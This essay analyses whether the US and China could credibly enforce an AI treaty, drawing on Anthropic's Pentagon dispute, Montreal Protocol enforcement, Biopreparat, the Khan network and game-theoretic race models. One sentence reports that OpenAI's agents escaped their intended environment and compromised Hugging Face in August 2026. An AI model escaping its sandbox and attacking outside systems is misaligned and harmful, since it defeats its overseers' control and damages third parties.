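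On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

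### What the dispute shows about state power

The government was able to hurt Anthropic quickly, and several agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's announcement. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That estimate cannot be checked, because a preliminary injunction blocked most of the measures from late March. MeriTalk reported in April that, under the narrower restrictions that remained, military contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could still buy it.

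The government did not get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept both exclusions. Anthropic's revenue continued to grow, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the government was defending the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model.

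Supporters of the Pentagon think it was Anthropic that had too much power. AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, argues that a supplier cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which both courts said it could do, but it does not explain why other companies should have to stop dealing with Anthropic.

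The dispute is limited evidence about treaties because the government was trying to remove a company's limits, whereas a treaty would impose them. None of the government's actions would have stopped Anthropic from training a model, and a developer with no military customers would have had much less to fear. The case shows that judges read these statutes closely and that a company can keep a dispute going for most of a year. To enforce a treaty, a government would need a law that plainly covered training, because using one written to address sabotage invites this kind of litigation.

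### Proposals for government-run AI

Some people want the US government to direct AI development. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. It proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, under which the government would have paid for the work and set its purpose without owning the developers.

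The comparison has since become common in Washington. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the army integrate science and defence as it did in the Second World War. But Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thought it was already too late for governments to monopolise the technology.

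In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In her view, the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race leaves it less. She also points out that AI can cause harm after a public release, when people misuse a model on a large scale, a risk that has no equivalent with nuclear weapons.

She does find one part of the analogy useful. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. This concentration of power is a reason for outside checks on AI companies but a poor argument for nationalising them, because a government takeover could move the decision from a chief executive to a president.

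A government can also take partial control of a company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could require the developer to get government consent for training runs above a certain size. This would be more useful for a treaty than an ordinary minority stake like the government's in Intel. But the government got its golden share as a condition of approving a foreign takeover, and it has no comparable leverage over an American developer with no foreign buyer.

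Full nationalisation would be very expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and if the government took over Anthropic, it might also inherit the company's huge spending commitments.

### Whether public ownership would help a treaty

A government could stop AI developers more easily if it owned them. It could cancel a training run, as it once cancelled orders for warheads, without needing a licensing law. Two governments that owned their developers could also agree on a joint pause without raising antitrust problems.

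Verification would probably become harder if a state ran the AI project itself, because the project might be as closed to foreign inspectors as the government's warhead plants. A foreign government can also learn something about a commercial model by paying to use it, but it could not do this with a classified model.

A state project could also alarm rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that China would act against a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence and might sabotage it. The rivalry already has a military side, since Washington restricts chip exports partly to hold back China's armed forces. But nationalisation would remove many of the commercial customers and public products that now give developers non-military reasons to build AI.

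The nuclear record gives little evidence that state ownership leads to early restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union completely controlled their weapons programmes but did not agree to limit their strategic arsenals until 1972, 27 years after the first atomic bomb. A law requiring a licence for large training runs would give a government most of the power to stop work that ownership would, while leaving developers as civilian companies that inspectors could visit.

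## Whether a government can credibly promise that its AI companies will comply

A government that passes a licensing law for AI training still has to persuade other governments that it will enforce the law. A treaty partner may doubt that the government has the legal power to restrain its developers, that it will use that power while its own companies are ahead, or that anyone abroad would find out about a breach. A new statute resolves only the first doubt. Penalties are needed to address the second, and inspections to address the third.

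### Credible commitments and two-level games

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be difficult, easy to detect or damaging to whoever made it. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion by letting a developer ignore a treaty, but would lose $30 billion in trade if its partners found out. If it cared only about money, it would keep its word whenever the chance of discovery was above one in three. Inspections make the promise more credible by raising that chance, and sanctions do so by increasing the loss.

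In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam dropped the assumption that a government is a single decision-maker and described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator has to satisfy both foreign governments and the legislators, companies and voters at home. Putnam called the deals that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set", and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

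Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long a developer must wait before using a new AI model to help build the next. Congress would accept up to 75 days and China insists on at least 60, so any figure from 60 to 75 would work. If lobbying cuts Congress's maximum to 50, no figure is acceptable to both sides. If the president signs for 75 days anyway and Congress refuses to pass the law, the United States breaks its promise even though the president meant to keep it. Putnam called this involuntary defection.

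The political scientist Robert Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision, formal or informal, that an international agreement needs. For an AI treaty, that would include a judge's ruling on an AI licensing law and a developer's choice to obey it.

### Senate votes and changes of president

Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a US treaty, so 34 can block one when all 100 are present. In 1996, President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48.

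Even an approved treaty may not give the president power over the people who have to comply. In 2004 the International Court of Justice told the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans, most of them on death row, because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the instruction bound Texas, because Congress had passed no law requiring compliance. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

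A US president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but the next president can drop it just as easily. In 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders of this while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. President Trump withdrew the United States from the resulting deal in 2018.

Congress could remove much of this doubt by legislating before the president signs. The foreign partner could then read the law, and no later president could repeal it alone. To avoid binding American companies before the other country binds its own, Congress could make their duties start only when the other country's do. A president might still leave the treaty, but the companies would stay bound until Congress changed the law.

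American promises to China currently depend heavily on President Trump. In November 2026, he told President Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party had just lost ground in the midterm elections.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and the Communist Party leadership controls the committee. Xi can therefore be much surer than Trump of getting a treaty approved, but no Chinese institution could hold him to it afterwards.

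### Lawsuits and laws that presidents do not enforce

Anthropic kept its dispute with the Pentagon in court for most of 2026, and a developer could fight a licensing law the same way. Judges would also be less inclined to side with the regulator than they once were, because since 2024 federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A 90-day waiting period could easily run out while a judge had the rule on hold.

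During the Second World War, Congress barred courts from suspending price controls while a challenge was pending, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1944. A law limiting AI training could send all challenges to one court and keep the limits in force until that court ruled.

Legal power is not enough if the president does not want to use it, as the law on TikTok shows. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell the app's American business or lose its place in American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and renewed the order several times while he arranged a sale.

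A foreign government would therefore have reason to ask for penalties that can be enforced without the president. The law could forbid chip suppliers and cloud companies from serving an unlicensed developer, and let states or private parties sue those that did. Most suppliers would then hesitate to serve such a developer, even with a president's assurance, because they could owe large damages.

The executive branch can also be forceful when it chooses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use finished models, so they are weaker evidence that the government could control what a developer does with a model internally.

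### Company money and company knowledge

Developers can lobby to narrow the range of treaties the United States could ratify. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigned against supporters of strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. A treaty partner would see that the industry can fund opposition to a treaty as readily as support for it.

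Governments also rely on what developers tell them, and a treaty partner would get that information second-hand. Independent testing of the models would only partly solve this. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Safety Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that includes audits of models, security and company governance. An international network of government safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Treaty partners could then see the evidence without relying on one government to pass it on. But the proposal assumes that states would let an international body stop their leading companies, and no existing network of these institutes has anything like that authority.

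### Training abroad and blaming the company

American companies could realistically avoid an American law by training abroad, because they already have large projects overseas, such as the data centre campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. The United States could apply its law to these companies abroad, and could also export chips only to countries that report large training runs.

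Belfield describes one way to check data centres without seeing what they are computing. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. The method depends on a complete list of chips, so it would miss smuggled ones.

A government might also let a company break the rules and then deny knowing about it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of companies to steal commercial secrets. Three years later US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with years of such thefts, alleging that they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted with China's Ministry of State Security. A senior American official said China had broken its promise, and China denied it. The word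 "knowingly" meant that the Americans had to prove what officials in Beijing knew.

A treaty on AI could cut off a state's access to chips or markets whenever a developer under its jurisdiction broke the limit, whether or not the government knew. The state would then gain nothing by pleading ignorance. This rule would sometimes punish a government that had supervised its companies properly, so it would suit a few serious and easily proven breaches better than minor ones such as late reports.

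### The case that private developers make promises more believable

Limits on a ruler can make the ruler's promises more credible. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued this about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). After the revolution of 1688, the king could no longer default on his debts without Parliament's consent, so lenders trusted him with far more money. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. War also increased the government's need to borrow, but it could not have borrowed that much without willing lenders.

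The courts and investors that make it hard for the US government to promise anything would also make it hard for it to cheat in secret. Syria's government hid much of its chemical weapons programme from inspectors for a decade. By contrast, anyone can read the terms on which the US military used Claude, because a court published them. Anthropic has disclosed in its share documents what it has committed to spend on computing. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both the incident and OpenAI's decision to pause parts of its frontier work were public by early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

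This openness has large gaps. The Claude contract became public because the company and the government were in a dispute. If both wanted to evade a treaty, there would be no lawsuit, and the government could classify the work. Boeing had shareholders, auditors and a listing in New York, and its employees still deceived the regulator about the 737 MAX. Company filings are written for investors, so they may reveal a $10 billion data centre but not which model is writing a developer's code.

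The advantage is also uneven. Some Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Z.ai, publish accounts too, but China has no independent courts or press to follow up on what those accounts leave out. American openness might reassure Beijing a little, but Washington would get much less reassurance in return, so private ownership cannot replace inspection.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

Anthropic was not the only developer that felt unable to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The letter had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.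 The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments and outside testing, puts evaluators inside the companies and lets the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

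OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. The measure is attractive for a treaty because an inspector could calculate it on a secret sample of text. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that it is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

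Amodei proposes a law, which would be more useful to a treaty partner than an agreement among American developers. Such an agreement would leave a foreign government with nobody to hold responsible, and it might also breach antitrust law.

The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. He had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for slow service. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

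That is a fair answer to the complaint about bureaucracy, but not to the concern that large companies will capture the regulator. They can afford evaluators and lawyers that a newcomer cannot, and they know enough to steer the people writing the tests. Against this, most proposals exempt small developers, and Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. A waiting period is also an odd way for a leading company to protect its position, since that company would be the first to lose the use of its best model. The ozone treaty worked even though DuPont stood to profit from it. The danger of capture seems a better reason to keep developers from writing or marking their own tests than to have no tests.

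### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in May 2026, and the first round under Trump was due in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that at that round the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

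After the leaders met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese wrote "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). It is not publicly known whether an escape like the one at OpenAI in August would count as an incident.

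Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise is about the two governments' own forces, so neither has to regulate a company to keep it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

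None of this limits what a company may train, and Trump does not seem to want such a limit. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### A waiting period, followed through both countries

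If the two governments nevertheless turned Amodei's idea into a treaty, a developer that finished training a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build a successor. The table shows what keeping that promise would involve in each country, as of early December 2026.

| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Define "much stronger" | No agreed measure | No agreed measure |
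| Approve the treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, or an executive agreement that the next president could drop | The Standing Committee, almost certainly, if Xi wanted it |
| Make it binding on developers | Fails: no federal law covers a developer's internal use of its models | Fails for now: the rules cover public services, though the government could add to them quickly |
| Learn that a model is finished | California receives summaries of risks from internal use, but on no schedule that fits a 90-day wait | Companies register before a public launch, which may come later or never |
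| Check that nobody uses it early | Fails: no inspectors and no duty to keep records | Fails for the same reasons |
| Stop a developer that does | Emergency powers that no court has tested on this | Officials could probably stop it with a warning |
| Answer to the other government | An incident channel with no published rules | The same channel |

Without a statute, the United States could not credibly promise that its AI developers would wait, because the president could only ask them to. China's leaders could require their developers to wait within weeks if they chose to, but their promise would not be credible either, because the United States would have little beyond the Chinese government's word that Alibaba or DeepSeek was complying.

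Some of the difficulty lies in specifying the promise. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their thresholds for extra regulation from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a 10,000-fold range. One pair of researchers wanted thresholds revised as often as every couple of months. A figure fixed in a treaty would soon be outdated, so the two countries would need a joint committee that could change it without another Senate vote. The countries would also have to agree on a single waiting period, or explain why one model must wait 60 days and another 90.

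"Helping" is harder still to define. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies. An inspector would have to tell whether last month's code came from the new model, which is forbidden, or the old one, which is allowed. The developer keeps the logs that would show this, and could alter them.

A stricter rule would be easier to check. It could require each developer to keep the new model on separate machines during the wait and open it only to safety testers. Inspectors would watch who and what connected to those machines, much as Soviet inspectors in Utah watched the road out of a missile plant without going inside. They would still need to know about every model, and they would miss a second copy on undeclared chips.

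A cheat gains at most about three months by breaking the waiting period, less than by breaking a larger promise, so inspectors can deter cheating with a lower chance of discovering it. If AI speeds up research so much that three months decides who leads, cheats would have far more to gain.

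## Breaking an agreement for profit and breaking it for security

A company might break an AI treaty to make money, while a government might break one because it fears falling behind a rival. These motives need different remedies. If a company cheats for profit, its government can make cheating unprofitable. But a government that cheats out of fear may accept heavy losses, and no higher authority can fine it.

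### When it pays to obey

A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a required safety test. If inspectors detect half of such violations and the penalty is $300 million, the expected penalty is $150 million, so the developer runs the test. If they detect only a fifth, the expected penalty falls to $60 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to deter the developer.

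The table applies this to a company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day, and assumes that regulators detect half of all violations. The ban on sales is hypothetical.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Largest gain it would deter | The same gain in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum fine for one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 4 minutes |
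| The EU's maximum fine | About $2 billion | About $1 billion | 5½ days |
| A 30-day ban on sales | About $5.5 billion in lost revenue | About $2.8 billion | 15 days |

California's fine would deter very little by itself, even if every violation were detected, though a company may also obey the law to keep its customers and staff. Revenue is only a rough guide to what cheating is worth, and a legislature could not know the real gain when it set the fine. A ban on sales or training has the advantage that a company loses more from it as its business grows.

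A state makes a similar calculation, but its penalty is the reaction of other states. They might stop selling it chips, close their markets to it or abandon the agreement themselves. Most of these reactions also hurt the states that carry them out, so they are less certain than a fine.

The hardest case is a company whose government also wants the gain from a breach. That government decides how many inspectors to hire and how large the fine should be. For the $100 million safety test, it could cut the chance of detection to one in ten and the penalty to $50 million. The expected penalty would be $5 million, and the government could still tell its treaty partners that it had a law. Compliance would then depend on whether foreigners could detect the breach without that government's help and were willing to respond.

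### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, by 2010. The amount in the air should then have fallen faster, but measurements from 13 remote sites showed that by 2013 it was falling more slowly (NOAA, 2021). In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had risen by more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent (NOAA, *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*).

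Scientists then used wind data to trace polluted air back from monitoring stations in East Asia. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Caixin Global (2019) reported that China disputed the evidence.

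The motive was money. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presented evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," a refrigerator manufacturer told The New York Times (*In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to China*). One company put the saving at about 1,000 yuan ($150) a tonne, while fines ranged from 5,000 to 1 million yuan, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"*. At that rate, a factory using 100 tonnes a year saved 100,000 yuan. The lowest fine would not have deterred it even if detection had been certain, while the highest would have deterred it if the chance of detection was above one in ten.

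China's first prosecution allows a similar calculation. Minghe Insulation Materials used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases*. The authorities confiscated 1.4 million yuan of profit and fined the company another 700,000 yuan. If the confiscated profit was all that Minghe had gained, cheating was profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above two in three. One employee also received a ten-month prison sentence, which may deter managers more than a fine on their employer.

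Some local officials made detection even less likely. In Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, an investigator says employees boasted that municipal offices phoned to warn them of inspections. National policy also unintentionally made cheating more attractive. The government wanted better-insulated buildings, which increased demand for foam, but it also restricted supplies of the main legal foaming agent, which raised its price.

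The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021) reported that after the discovery, officials visited all 16 Chinese producers of carbon tetrachloride, the chemical used to make CFC-11, and installed equipment to monitor their output in real time. Emissions soon fell. The table gives NOAA's estimates in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
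| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the global decline in CFC-11 emissions, give or take 30 percentage points. The source of the rest is unknown because the monitoring network has gaps. Officials had investigated 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in samples from ten and closed two illegal plants, according to VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs*. The Environmental Investigation Agency thought these plants were too few to explain the emissions. Many producers may have stopped because they expected inspectors, or because the publicity scared away their customers.

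Foreign scientists could detect the breach without China's permission because the gas spread around the world. The central government had little reason to damage its reputation to protect small foam makers, so exposing the breach was enough to make it tighten enforcement. An illegal AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, and a government might value the run far more than cheap insulation.

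### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it as it was starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation, which came to employ 30,000 to 40,000 people.

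Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide weapons work behind civilian biotechnology and drug enterprises, according to *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Creating Biopreparat and running it for its first 15 years probably cost at least 1.5 billion roubles. The Ministry of Defence had its own plants, with perhaps another 15,000 workers.

The Soviet government wanted military strength, not profit, and it seems to have acted partly on a mistake. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, but American intelligence spread false stories that it continued in secret. Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they believed the United States was doing the same, according to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas described in the Bangor Daily News (2012).

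The convention has no inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

A fine on Biopreparat would only have moved money from one part of the Soviet state to another. Inspections might have done more. They might have exposed Soviet violations, and if Soviet experts had been able to visit the former American weapons plants, Soviet leaders might have had less reason to expand their own. A treaty meant to restrain frightened governments has to give each of them evidence that the others have stopped.

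Biopreparat is also a reason not to assume that an AI project is harmless just because a civilian organisation runs it. A government could hide military training runs in a company's data centres, so inspectors would need access to public and private data centres on the same terms.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He helped Pakistan build its bomb, and from the late 1980s his network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Traders in Dubai handled orders, a Malaysian factory made some of the parts, and engineers and businesses in Europe supplied other parts.

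In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship that was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February and said he had acted without the government's authority. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later withdrew the confession and said the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Pakistan denied trading the technology for North Korean missiles, and it never let foreign investigators question Khan directly.

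The private suppliers wanted money, and the governments that bought from them wanted weapons. Whether Pakistan's government approved of the sales, failed to notice them or chose not to look is still disputed. A tougher fine in Malaysia or Switzerland might have deterred a supplier but would not have changed Pakistan's policy.

The penalties were light for nearly everyone. In 2012 a Swiss court convicted three members of a family of engineers who had worked for the network, but none of them had to return to prison. Other states had power over Pakistan but used it for goals they considered more urgent. The United States, for example, needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and named it a major ally four months after Khan's confession.

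In April 2004, the UN Security Council responded to the problem of private suppliers by adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to outlaw private trafficking in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of related materials. It works through national law, as the treaties on chemical plants and airlines do, so like them it is weak when a government does not want to enforce it.

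### Where frontier AI fits

Frontier AI resembles the Khan network in combining commercial and security motives, although AI companies operate openly and legally. Which motive for breaking an agreement is stronger depends on the rule. A developer might skip an expensive test to launch a product sooner, but this would add little to its government's security. Protecting models from theft costs the company money but serves the government's interest. A government may have a security motive to break a limit on how capable models can become, since it may fear that obeying the limit will leave the country weaker than a rival.

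Commercial motives may be easier to govern because regulators can make violations less profitable. In one example from the ozone treaty, the United States now limits imports of hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, through allowances, and AutoZone, a car parts retailer, imported more than its allowances covered. The government cancelled allowances for about 21,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and gave another 10,900 tonnes' worth to other companies, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information on illegal trade (production and consumption) reported by parties*. AutoZone therefore lost business that its competitors could take.

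Competitors also have a reason to report cheating. The Ozone Secretariat records that in 2020 tips from within the industry led Chinese officials to four illegal producers of related chemicals, one of which had made only 1.8 tonnes. Each paid a fine of 1 million yuan. To get similar tips about AI, a regulator could reward employees who report secret training runs. A developer that would never slow down alone might agree to do so if the same rules applied to its rivals.

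However, commercial and national rivalry can reinforce each other. Investors expect AI companies to grow, and Anthropic would still have large spending commitments to meet if a treaty slowed it down. A company in that position has an incentive to tell its government that a limit would help China, and a government that already fears China has good reason to believe the claim and weaken the limit. The Chinese government can then cite American development when it relaxes limits on its own companies, and each country's fears attract more investment in AI.

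This second argument is convincing about penalties that a government imposes on its own companies. It is weaker about foreign penalties, such as losing access to the European market. These can still work when a government shares its company's motive, if other states can detect the breach and are prepared for retaliation. They would do little against a secret military project with nothing to sell.

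### Formal models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or states, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

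A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of

μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the danger disappears.

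Companies and states may differ in enmity, or how much each would mind losing to a rival. A company that loses to a competitor may still earn money in a growing market, while a government may see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival. If so, a race between two states would be more dangerous than one between two companies. But Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate enmity for either, and a company near bankruptcy might also care a great deal about winning.

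The model's most surprising result is that information can increase the danger. If the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This may not count against inspections under a treaty, because the model contains no agreement and the teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does later.

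Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information because their players can respond. In their model, two profit-maximising companies choose at each moment how fast to develop AI. Safety improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the leading company's AI development gets ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

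The companies race when the danger is low, but once it is high enough, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced, and safety improves at half the maximum speed of development. Both companies would then earn more by developing only as fast as safety improves if racing carried an average risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. A company that starts racing gains little, because its rival sees this and races too. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to maintain because breaking away becomes more attractive.

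The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. The result is encouraging because it means companies can show restraint without good intentions. However, their executives must believe that the danger is high, and they may not.

Models of races between countries vary more in their conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two rival economies that cut safety to the minimum. Each values its own capability and dislikes its rival's, and the formula for their security leaves out shared disasters, so the pessimistic result is almost built into the assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, which it likens to the United States and China, and acknowledges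 that the real race may also include companies and smaller states.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines whether two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each receives a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the cheating is discovered in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better for that country than waiting. With these values, a country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 32 per cent.

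The time available for detection shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years into it. Faster detection is more expensive, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

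The exact dates are unreliable because Gan has no evidence for some of the values and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. The 32 per cent is also only enough to make cheating a bad bet. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, which might be unacceptable if one success could decide the race.

An AI treaty would involve both governments and companies, but Fudenberg and Koh model only companies, and Gan models only countries. Such a treaty might rely on each country's regulator to discover secret training runs and report them abroad. If a regulator discovered half of the runs and reported half of those, the other country would have a 25 per cent chance of finding out about any given run. In Gan's example, that would be too low to deter cheating.
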